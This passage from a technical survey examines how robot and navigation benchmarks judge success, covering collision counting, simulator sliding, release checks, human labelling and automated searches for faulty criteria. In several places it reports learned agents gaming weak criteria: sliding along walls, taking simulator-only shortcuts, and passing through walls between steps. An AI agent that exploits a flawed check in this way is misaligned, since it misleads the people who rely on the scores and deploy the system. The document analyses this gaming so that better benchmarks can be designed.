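If the robot racks the mug unrinsed, the counter stays at 1. If it then takes the mug back, rinses it and racks it again, the counter reaches 3 and the episode passes. A designer who never wants a dirty mug on the rack has to prohibit racking before rinsing as well. "Rinse it, then rack it" could mean either rule, and the two give different results when the robot corrects its mistake.

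These checks use only the recorded steps, so an episode still passes if the robot crosses a corner of the wet patch between two recorded positions.

### Contact in successful episodes

In navigation, hitting walls and furniture is the obvious thing to forbid. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) measures how often agents do this in language-guided navigation. Its benchmark, VLN-SAFE, runs published agents on existing test routes and records contact alongside the usual scores.

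The evaluation covered six agents on 1,839 Room-to-Room (R2R) episodes in unfamiliar buildings, using the continuous version of the task, in which agents move in small steps. An agent succeeds if it takes a stop action within 3 m of the goal by geodesic distance, using at most 500 actions. Seq2Seq and CMA are baselines from 2020. StreamVLN and OmniNav are vision-language-action models, while ETPNav and ETP-R1 build a map of connected places and plan over it.

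The simulator, Habitat, stores the walkable floor as a *navigation mesh*, a map of where a robot of a given size can be. When a forward command would take the agent off the mesh, the simulator shortens the move. If p is the agent's starting position, p* the position it should have reached and p′ the position it did reach, all in metres, the simulator records a collision when

‖p′ − p‖² + 10⁻⁵ < ‖p* − p‖².

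VLN-SAFE counts a contact whenever the agent moves less far than it tried to. A shortfall of about 0.02 mm on a 25 cm step is enough, so even very light grazes count. The test doesn't measure force or damage, and it can't detect an object missing from the mesh.

A simulator setting determines what happens when an agent hits an obstacle. Under *sliding*, the agent glides along the obstacle's edge and usually makes some progress. Under *blocking*, it stays at or near where it started the step. Pham and colleagues ran each agent on the same episodes under both settings. They also ran two agents on 1,223 episodes from Room-Across-Room (RxR), which has longer routes.

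| Agent and routes | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav, R2R | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| ETP-R1, R2R | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav, R2R | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| StreamVLN, R2R | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% |
| CMA, R2R | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq, R2R | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% |
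| ETP-R1, RxR | 64.4% | 24.9% | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| ETPNav, RxR | 58.0% | 23.4% | 78.3% | 62.9% |

With sliding enabled, as is usual for published results, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful R2R episodes included a collision. The newer agents succeeded far more often than the two baselines, but their successes were about as likely to include a collision. In successful episodes with a collision, the median first collision came 32% to 46% of the way through, depending on the agent, so collisions weren't confined to the final approach.

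If every episode with contact counted as a failure, OmniNav would drop from first to fourth in success rate. Only about 29% of its episodes are successes without contact, compared with 37.7% for ETP-R1, 34.4% for StreamVLN and 34.0% for ETPNav.

### How sliding raises success rates

Blocking cut success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points on R2R and by more for the same agents on RxR. Agents often kept pressing against the same obstacle. Pham and colleagues counted an agent as stuck when five forward commands in a row produced no movement. Agents got stuck in 4.2% to 6.3% of R2R episodes under sliding and in 43.4% to 70.5% under blocking.

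Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of the runs that succeeded with sliding and involved contact failed under blocking. So did 11% to 42% of the successful sliding runs without contact, even though the setting has no effect until the agent touches something. Other differences between the runs, such as random choices by the agent, probably explain the losses in the second group. They would also turn some failures into successes, so they may account for little of the overall drop.

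The share of successes with contact fell under blocking for most agents, but this does not mean they drove more safely. StreamVLN's share fell from 38.5% to 17.6%, while the share of its actions that ended in a collision rose from 6.8% to 41.4%. Many of its episodes with contact had become failures, which the first measure excludes. A benchmark that reports contact only for successful episodes can therefore make an agent look better when it collides more.

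Researchers have known about this problem for years. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian and colleagues compared navigation agents in a simulator and on a physical robot. The agents had learned to slide along walls and take shortcuts that a real robot couldn't use, so differences between agents in the simulator poorly predicted differences on the robot. Even so, among papers with standard results for continuous language-guided navigation, Pham and colleagues found only three that stated which setting they had used.

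### Why failure to move is a poor sign of contact

Some navigation software has no access to the simulator's collision flag, so it treats a failure to move as a collision. Pham and colleagues reproduced this method by counting a collision when a forward command moved the agent less than 0.1 mm.

Suppose an agent touching a long, straight wall tries to move 25 cm at an angle of 30 degrees to it. If the simulator allows sliding, the agent travels 25 × cos 30° = 21.7 cm along the wall. The simulator's flag records a collision because the move is 3.3 cm short, but the movement test does not. Even at 89 degrees, almost head-on, the agent slides about 4 mm and the movement test misses the contact.

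With sliding enabled, the movement test missed 77.7% to 87.6% of the R2R episodes with contact. It detected contact in only 6.4% of ETP-R1's successes, compared with 41.7% for the simulator's flag. The movement test is still useful for finding stuck agents.

A limit on collisions also has to define a collision. Pham and colleagues call each shortened move a collision step and each unbroken run of them a collision event. Under blocking, CMA averaged 299.8 collision steps but only 3.63 collision events per episode, because it kept pressing against the same obstacles. Its average would far exceed the cap of 40 collisions used in *Sim2Real Predictivity* if the cap counted steps, but would be well below it if the cap counted events.

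### What a collision guard changed

Pham and colleagues also built a *collision guard*, a program that can override a trained agent's forward commands. It does this when the agent is in nearly the same position and facing nearly the same way as in an earlier attempt that moved it less than 1 cm, or when depth images show that the step would leave less than 5 cm between the agent's body and an obstacle.

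The guard then searches for the smallest turn that gives a clear two-step path, moves the agent one step along it and returns control. To avoid trapping the agent, the guard lets forward commands through after three depth warnings in a row or twelve in an episode.

Under blocking, the guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps for the five R2R agents tested with it and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. OmniNav gained the most, going from 31.4% to 60.7%. Most of the gain came from episodes in which the unguarded agent had got stuck. In many of the episodes lost to blocking, the agent could therefore have reached the goal without sliding if it had tried another direction. However, the guard chose between 8% and 20% of the actions, so these scores measure the combined performance of agent and guard.

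With sliding enabled, the guard made no statistically clear difference to success for the four agents tested, but it raised the share of all episodes that ended in success without contact by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points. Much of the contact was evidently avoidable, but the ordinary success criterion had not penalised it.

A test of the guard's parts on ETP-R1, under blocking, separates progress from clean driving:

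| Version | Success | Success without contact |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Memory of failed moves only | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth warnings only | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| Full guard | 57.4% | 39.2% |
| Guard with perfect knowledge of the mesh | 62.6% | 61.3% |

Someone who looked only at success would choose the memory-only version, which had no more clean successes than the version with no guard. Nearly all of the successes in the last row were free of contact, which is the best evidence that a no-contact rule would be reasonable here. Pham and colleagues haven't tested the guard on a real robot, which wouldn't have perfect knowledge of the mesh. The guard also needs depth images from all around the robot, which many robots can't provide.

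### Passing through walls between two steps

A simulator that checks only where a step ends can let an agent jump through a wall. If the agent is a disk of radius r and the wall has thickness b, the disk's centre must stay at least r from both faces, so the forbidden strip is b + 2r wide. An agent that crosses at a right angle can jump the strip if its step is longer than that. With a wall 6 units thick and a disk of radius 4, a step of 15 units would be enough. The agent could also cut the corner of a doorway, with both ends of the step in free space and the doorpost in between.

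A *swept-disk test* prevents this by checking the whole area that the disk covers during the step. It detects contact if any point on the line between the centre's two positions is closer to the wall than r. Shi and colleagues use this test in the strict version of TwoRoom they used to evaluate LeCompass. An ordinary version allows the jumps above if its simulator checks only the end of each step, and the usual criterion would count them as successes because it considers only the distance to the target.

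The strict version corrects the agent's movement but does not count touching a wall as a failure. The disk slides along any wall it hits, so an agent can scrape along the wall to the door and still succeed. The agent still counts as having arrived when its centre is less than 16 pixels from the target, so if the forbidden strip is narrower than that, an agent on the wrong side of the wall could pass. Stopping illegal movement, penalising contact and measuring distance around walls are three separate fixes.

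### Reaching the target and letting go

Shi and colleagues scored Cube, the pick-and-place task, under two criteria. The usual criterion requires the cube to come within 4 cm of its target at some point in the episode. Their second criterion, semantic completion, also requires the robot to finish releasing the cube and the cube to be in the target region after the third command to open the gripper. LeCompass met the usual criterion in 869 of 1,000 episodes and semantic completion in 860.

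The gap is small because LeCompass places and releases the cube with a program that begins the release only after the gripper has held the cube close to the target for several observations in a row. Two other controllers that used the same program also had small gaps, although their success rates differed. One executed the first action sequence it generated, without using a model to choose between candidates, and the other picked up the cube by fixed rules.

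Shi and colleagues then forced the gripper open while the robot was carrying the cube. They ran this test both with and without letting the robot try to pick the cube up again.

| Controller and test | Within 4 cm at any time | Completed after release |
|---|---|---|
| LeCompass | 869 | 860 |
| Same release program, first action sequence | 853 | 848 |
| Same release program, fixed rules | 928 | 925 |
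| LeCompass, gripper forced open, recovery on | 837 | 804 |
| LeCompass, gripper forced open, recovery off | 397 | 58 |

With recovery off, the 4 cm rule counted nearly seven times as many successes as the completion rule. In 326 of the 397 successes under the 4 cm rule, the cube first came within 4 cm of the target before the program had confirmed that the robot had lost its grip. The robot completed none of the 843 episodes in which the program confirmed a lost grip. The gap between the two rules would probably also be large for a planner that carries the cube through the target without stopping, as LeFlow did in the comparison of first-hit and final-state success.

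An episode can still meet the completion rule without the robot doing the whole task, because the rule requires a release but doesn't require the robot to have picked up or carried anything. The cube started outside the target and reached it later in only 833 episodes, so at least 27 of the 860 completions began with the cube already in place. Shi and colleagues' breakdown of the failures also implies that in 59 completions the cube was never lifted 5 cm while the gripper was touching it.

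In a separate test of a planner without the release program, Shi and colleagues did check whether the robot carried the cube. The cube reached its target after the start in 113 of 486 episodes, but the robot met their criterion for carrying it there in only 75. Benchmarks of pick-and-place skill should report the 75, though the 113 is acceptable if the task is only to move the cube.

### Events that a final check cannot recover

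Several of RobotWorld's 84 simulated tasks include checks on what happens during an episode. In reverse parking, the vehicle has to enter the space backwards, stay within the boundaries and finish in the right pose. Yang and colleagues specify that a correct final pose can't make up for an earlier violation, so a car that drives in forwards, turns round inside the space and stops in the right pose fails.

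The piano task shows why an event needs a careful definition. If the melody repeats a note, the robot has to release the key before pressing it again. A checker that counted every step with the key down would count one long press as many notes. Let d_t be 1 if the key is down at step t and 0 otherwise. A new press happens at step t only when d_t = 1 and d_{t−1} = 0.

A criterion that counts events also needs to specify what each event must achieve. In a drone-juggling task, the evaluator counts valid hits and, separately, how many of them send the ball high enough to meet a 3.5 m threshold. Without this height requirement, a drone could collect hits by tapping the ball a few centimetres into the air. Claude Opus 5.5 made 15 valid hits, 14 of which met the requirement, while GPT-6 Astra made three, one of which met it.

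Some conditions must hold throughout a fixed period, so a single violation fails the task. Others allow the agent to start again. In a task where a drone has to keep a hanging load steady, losing control resets the timer, but the drone can still succeed by holding the load steady for the last two seconds. Astra failed an inverted-pendulum task with a fixed period. It finished with the tip only 2.45 cm from its target, but the tip had been outside the 20 cm limit when checking began, half a second into the episode. The pendulum was also steady for only the last 0.565 seconds instead of the required full second.

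Such conditions are harder to verify with physical robots. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on 16 household tasks, each with a simulated and a physical version. In one task, the robot has to lift a jelly, put it back and let go without damaging it at any point. Astra failed all three trials in each version. A program checks the conditions in simulation, but people judge the physical trials afterwards from video, so they could miss damage on a side of the jelly that the cameras didn't show.

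### Correct answers from an agent that never arrived

A required event can also be an observation. In the test by Garg and colleagues described earlier, an agent that reached none of its targets still correctly answered 45.5% of the questions about a reference route, about as many as the same model answered without images.

Garg and colleagues then replayed the reference route in the simulator and gave the model the replay images listed as evidence in each question's record. Its score rose to 57.4%, so the route contained useful evidence that the agent had not collected. The 11.9-point gain doesn't measure the value of arriving alone, because the model also had the relevant images selected for it.

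One remedy would be to give credit only if the answer is correct and the agent has seen the evidence for it. If a_q is 1 for a correct answer to question q, and v_{q,t} is 1 when the agent's camera shows the evidence at step t, the score for that question is

a_q × max(v_{q,0}, …, v_{q,T}).

An agent that answers from a question's wording alone would then score zero whenever it missed the evidence. It could still get credit for a guess if the evidence happened to pass in front of the camera, since seeing the evidence doesn't prove that the agent used it.

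The designer also has to decide what counts as evidence, and Garg and colleagues found some errors of this kind in their own records. Some questions ask whether an object had disappeared from view by the end of the route. In one example, a bed is visible in the first two images and absent from the rest, but the record cites only the first two, which don't show that it disappeared. A model that reads the cited images correctly may conclude that the object never disappeared and be marked wrong. On this type of question, the model scored 39.6% in the replay, while the agent that chose its own actions scored 61.8%.

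Another type of question asks how many rooms the robot entered. Requiring the images had introduced a new way to answer without looking at them, because the number of images supplied in the replay equalled the right answer in 69 of 116 cases. A program that only counted images would have scored 59.5%, compared with the model's 68.1%.

These questions require specific observations. To establish that a bed went out of view, the agent needs an image with the bed and a later one without it. To count the rooms, it needs observations from every room, and the number of images must not reveal the answer.

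### Conditions that designers miss and conditions that exclude too much

A check on the trajectory covers only what its designer thought to forbid or require. Someone writing a rule about a box and a table will probably think to forbid moving the table only after a robot has done so. Wall contact is easier to foresee, but even a perfect collision test can't show that a robot would drive over a cat if the simulator has no cats. A rule that excludes one shortcut also leaves the others available, and an agent trained on the new criterion can learn to use them.

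Extra conditions can also reject good solutions. The completion rule for Cube requires a particular release sequence, so an arm that pushed the cube into place without ever closing its gripper would fail. In pushcut too, whether pushing should count as success depended on whether the task was to move the object or to grasp it. A rule that forbids all contact would fail a robot that gently pushes a half-open door, although a person would probably do the same.

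Designers can avoid some of this by specifying relations between objects instead of a sequence of movements. In RobotWorld, a task that specifies the final order of a stack doesn't necessarily specify the order in which the robot picks up the blocks. The robot can move a block aside and return to it later, as long as the finished stack is right. If the purpose is to follow a safety procedure, the order of the movements may matter, and the instruction should state it.

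When people reasonably disagree about whether something should count as a failure, the benchmark can report it separately. VLN-SAFE leaves the ordinary success rule unchanged and also reports the share of successes that included a collision. A hospital could then treat any contact as a failure. A warehouse whose robots have rubber bumpers could accept light contact, but it would also need a measure of force, because VLN-SAFE counts a graze and a full-speed crash as the same event.

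## Testing a criterion and the cost of making it stricter

Researchers can test a success criterion by comparing its results with a more trusted judgement of the same cases. For a robot benchmark, that judgement usually comes from people who read the instruction and watch the episode. A *false positive*, or spurious success, is an episode that passes the criterion although people say the robot didn't do the task. A *false negative* is an episode that fails the criterion although people say the robot did the task.

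Let p be the share of episodes that an agent really solves, α the share of its failures that the criterion passes, and β the share of its real successes that the criterion fails. The reported success rate is then

R = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

### How errors reverse a ranking

Suppose a criterion wrongly rejects 5% of each agent's real successes. Agent A solves 40% of the episodes and none of its failures pass, so it scores 38%. Agent B solves 30% of the episodes, but 20% of its failures pass. It gets 28.5 percentage points from real successes and 14 from false positives, so it scores 42.5% and ranks above Agent A.

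This can happen only if the error rates differ between the agents. If α and β are the same for both, R = α + p(1 − α − β), so as long as α + β is less than 1, the errors narrow the gap but the better agent stays ahead.

*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports human labels for 6,500 episodes of one policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, on 65 short kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark. The benchmark's criteria agreed with the human labels in 69.09% of episodes. The criteria passed 22.32% of the episodes that people labeled as failures and failed 37.16% of those they labeled as successes. In one episode that passed, the mug was lying on its side under a coffee dispenser. In another, the robot turned the heat under a kettle up instead of down, but passed because the knob was still in the low range.

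Lyu and colleagues then built an automatic judge, also called PROVE, that agreed with the people in 96.83% of episodes. They used it to rescore four other policies that had started from the same 6,500 states. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts of disagreements, assuming PROVE's verdicts are correct.

| Policy | Success, benchmark's criteria | Success, PROVE | Failures that passed | Successes that failed |
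|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.75% | 46.29% | 80% | 5% |
| RLDX-1 | 69.98% | 40.11% | 54% | 6% |
| PRTS | 66.08% | 43.91% | 56% | 21% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.06% | 41.12% | 21% | 1% |

RLDX-1 falls from second place to last. Reviewers who didn't know which verdict came from PROVE and which from the benchmark checked all 8,677 disagreements, and agreed with PROVE in 95.42% of them. Even if every case in which they agreed with the benchmark counted in favour of RLDX-1 and against PRTS, PRTS would still lead by 42.2% to 41.9%. The order of RLDX-1 and GR00T N1.5 is less certain, because the same cases could reverse it.

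With the same criteria and tasks, the false-positive rate ranges from 21% to 80% depending on the policy. The criteria overstated the success of these four policies by 12 to 40 points, but they would have understated that of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, giving it about 46% when people counted 58%. A benchmark author therefore can't assume that error rates measured on one policy hold for another.

### Replaying expert demonstrations

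The easiest way to test a criterion is to replay demonstrations of the task done properly and confirm that they pass. RoboTwin 2.0 builds in this test by keeping a starting state for evaluation only if a scripted expert passes from there.

If n independent replays all pass, the false-negative rate for episodes of that kind is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 replays put it under 1%. But this bound applies only to the expert's way of doing the task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the robot has to pick up one bottle with each arm, but the criterion also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table. The expert's episodes meet this extra condition, so replaying them doesn't reveal that the criterion fails a robot that lifts both bottles somewhere else.

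Replays of successful demonstrations can't reveal false positives, because they contain no failures. An author can create some failures with little extra work by cutting each demonstration short, for instance just before the gripper lets go. The criterion should reject all of these shortened episodes.

### Having people label a sample

Human labels can measure both kinds of error. It is best to sample passes and failures separately, because one of the two groups may be small. If people reject a share v of the passes and accept a share w of the failures, the corrected success rate is

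p = R(1 − v) + (1 − R)w.

For agent B, people would reject about 33% of the passes and accept about 2.6% of the failures, which corrects its success rate from 42.5% to 30%. With 100 labeled passes and 100 labeled failures, the standard error of this estimate is about 2 points, which is small enough to rank agent A above agent B again.

The same false positives make up 33% of B's passes but 20% of its actual failures, so a paper that reports a "false-positive rate" should specify which percentage it uses.

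Labels can't account for anything the labellers didn't see. In the RoboCasa365 study, labellers saw only the instruction, the initial scene and the final moments from several cameras, so they couldn't have noticed a robot hitting a cupboard halfway through. A second person relabelled 1,000 of the episodes and agreed with the first in 95.4% of them, so PROVE's 96.83% is about as high as agreement can meaningfully go with labels of this quality.

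Labelling is slow, so researchers increasingly use a vision-language model to judge success instead. When GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, received only the instruction and the final images, its judgments matched the human labels in 86.12% of the RoboCasa365 episodes. PROVE does better by setting the conditions for success before examining the final images. A model first writes conditions from the instruction, then revises them after seeing the initial scene and the target object, and again after seeing an artificial image of what success might look like. It then checks the real final images against the written conditions. Agreement with the human labels rose from 82.52% with the first list of conditions to 87.89% with the second and 96.83% with the third.

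The artificial image helped only in writing the conditions. When the model also saw it while judging the outcome, agreement fell to 90.42%, probably because the image shows one good result and the robot may have produced a different good one.

Most of this evidence comes from one simulator. *FailBench* (2026) collects labelled robot attempts from fourteen sources, twelve of them with real robots. Song and colleagues cite a balanced accuracy of 0.77 for the best model-based judge on it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. In the RoboCasa365 test, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.86 on this measure and the benchmark's own criteria scored 0.70. A model that judges well in one simulated kitchen may therefore do much worse elsewhere.

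### Trying to pass by any means

A third test is to look for false positives deliberately. An author can train a policy with the criterion as its only reward and watch what it learns, which is how pushcut was discovered. An author can also ask a language model to find the criterion's weak points, as Song and colleagues did with a system called SimAudit.

SimAudit writes two descriptions of a task, one from the instruction alone, listing what should be true at the end, and one from the code alone, listing what the criterion accepts. Where they differ, the system proposes a situation that the criterion is expected to misjudge. It produces that situation in the simulator, by robot motion where possible, and runs the unmodified criterion. A separate model that never sees the code then decides from pictures whether the robot did the task.

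In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot has to place a computer mouse on a stand. The criterion checks the horizontal distance between the two and whether the gripper has received a command to open. SimAudit held the mouse 21 cm above the stand and sent the command. The episode passed on the next simulation step, with the mouse still in the gripper.

SimAudit proposed 568 situations across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, and 183 of them produced the verdict it had predicted. After the picture review and removal of duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained.

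| Benchmark | Defects that pass failures | Defects that fail successes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |

A count of defects doesn't show how often they affect real policies. SimAudit found only one defect that fails successes in RoboCasa365, yet human labellers found that RoboCasa365's criteria had failed 37% of one policy's successes. A single defect can affect many episodes, and the search may have missed others because it proposes at most four situations per task. The labellers may also have accepted results that the picture review would have called unclear. An author needs both tests, because the search finds errors that no policy has yet exploited and the labels show which errors affect current policies.

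Song and colleagues corrected all 61 defects and rescored episodes from released policies. The verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes. The corrected criteria still accepted 1,233 expert episodes, so replaying those episodes couldn't have distinguished the faulty criteria from the corrected ones.

A criterion can also be applied correctly to a simulation that is itself wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of 260 RoboTwin episodes after repairing how the simulator handles contact. In the replays, 37 failures became successes and 36 successes became failures. The total number of successes only rose from 216 to 217, so comparing only the success rates would have missed these changes. Not all 73 reversals are due to the repair, because a replay repeats the same actions even when an object ends up slightly out of place. The clearest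 evidence of the repair's effect comes from the 40 failures in which a detector had already flagged suspicious contact, 34 of which became successes.

### Cases that are hard to call

Some errors come from different definitions of the task. *HarnessVLN* reports an episode in which the agent had to find a picture and stopped one step after its depth camera measured 1.20 m to it. The benchmark failed the agent because it was 2.15 m from the goal by the benchmark's measure, and the limit was 1.0 m. In another search for a picture, the agent stopped after a longer depth reading, 1.53 m, but passed because the benchmark put it 0.13 m from the goal.

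The camera measures the straight-line distance to a surface, while the benchmark uses the geodesic distance to a goal position. Someone watching the first episode would probably say the agent had found a picture, but 1.20 m would also have exceeded a 1.0 m limit measured to the picture itself. The failure is a false negative if the task is to find the picture, but not if the task is to stand next to it.

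A similar question arises when a robot does more than the instruction asked. In *ManipScope*, Li and colleagues score success separately from the robot's choice of object, so a robot that picks up a wrong object along with the right one may still pass unless the scene's own conditions rule it out. Across eleven scenes that test the choice of object, 84.6% of the failed episodes involved moving a wrong one. Moving an extra block might not matter to someone who asked for the red one, but moving an extra bottle of pills would matter to a pharmacist who asked for one.

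Many false negatives come from conditions that the instruction never mentions. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an analysis that traced 98 of one agent's 413 failures to criteria that the instruction left out or contradicted. In γ-Scape, Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the example solution out of the scoring. Each task comes with a program that solves it and a position where that program puts the object down, both of which help to construct the task. The evaluator checks only the requested outcome and any required steps, so a robot that puts the object elsewhere in the permitted area still succeeds.

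### When a stricter rule makes more errors

Adding a condition usually removes some false positives and creates some false negatives. For example, if a criterion passes every real success and 20% of failures, a new condition might reject 90% of those false positives but also 5% of the real successes.

For an agent that solves 30% of the episodes, the old rule is wrong in 14% of them and the new rule in 2.9%. For an agent that solves 90%, the old rule is wrong in 2% and the new rule in 4.7%. The two rules are equally accurate for an agent that solves about 78%, so a condition that is well worth adding for weak agents can do more harm than good once agents improve. The new rule also limits a perfect agent's measured success rate to 95%, which later readers could mistake for the limit of the technology.

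Correcting a criterion sometimes means making it less strict. Of the 61 defects that Song and colleagues found, 21 caused episodes to fail when they should have passed, and the usual fix was to drop a condition that the instruction didn't contain.

### Old scores and corrected scores

Any correction to a criterion makes new results no longer directly comparable with published ones. By late 2026, "success on Cube" with a goal 25 steps ahead and 50 actions could mean at least three things. *LeWAM* adds a gripper check to the original rule, and a third rule, by Nam and colleagues, also requires the gripper's yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis) to be within 0.10 radians (about 6 degrees) of the goal at the same step. Each rule is stricter than the one before, so the same episodes can only score the same or lower. As with the agent's position in Push-T, the extra conditions produce false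 negatives unless the task is to recreate the goal image.

Readers can miss such changes when a task keeps its name. Nam and colleagues also test Insert-Peg, a task originally about putting a peg into a slot. Their criterion compares the hand and the peg with a recorded moment and ignores the slot, so an agent can succeed by matching a moment when the peg has not yet reached the slot. They state that this differs from the original measure.

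*LeWAM* kept first-hit counting so that its results could be compared with the released LeWorldModel evaluation, but it corrected the Cube rule. It reported results for its zero-action and random controls under both versions of the rule. These results show how far the correction moved the floor, but not how much it would change a trained model's score.

The best argument for reporting old and new scores side by side is that no formula can convert one into the other. If error rates were fixed, a reader could recover the true success rate as (R − α)/(1 − α − β), where R is the reported rate, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. But applying the error rates measured for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to Awomo-0.5I's 86.75% gives an impossible 159%, so the error rates from one method don't carry over to the other. The only reliable way to compare a new method with an old one is to score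 both under the same rule. Scoring the same episodes under both rules also shows how much of an apparent change in performance comes from the rule.

The case for replacing the old rule is that people will keep using its scores while they are available. If both scores are reported, authors can emphasise whichever favours their method, and a leaderboard still has to sort by one of them. Keeping results comparable with earlier ones also has little value if the old ranking was wrong, as it was for RLDX-1.

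Faulty verdicts also get into training. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that automatic checks often label the demonstrations that robots learn from, so a false positive becomes an example to imitate. Lyu and colleagues trained the same policy with different rewards on 15 tasks. Its success rate was 52.00% when the reward came from the simulator's verdicts and 54.58% when it came from a small model trained to reproduce PROVE's verdicts. PROVE also judged the results, which may have favoured the policy trained with the small model.

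A reasonable compromise is to rank methods by the corrected rule, give it a new version number, and report the old score for the main baselines during a transition. This takes little extra work if both rules can be applied to the same episodes, as they were in the tests by Song and colleagues. But saved episodes may not be enough. Many benchmarks end an episode as soon as it passes the old rule, as happened with the mouse above the stand, so the recording can't show whether the robot would have put the mouse down a second later. Researchers then have to rerun the baselines, recording whether each episode passes the old rule but letting it continue.
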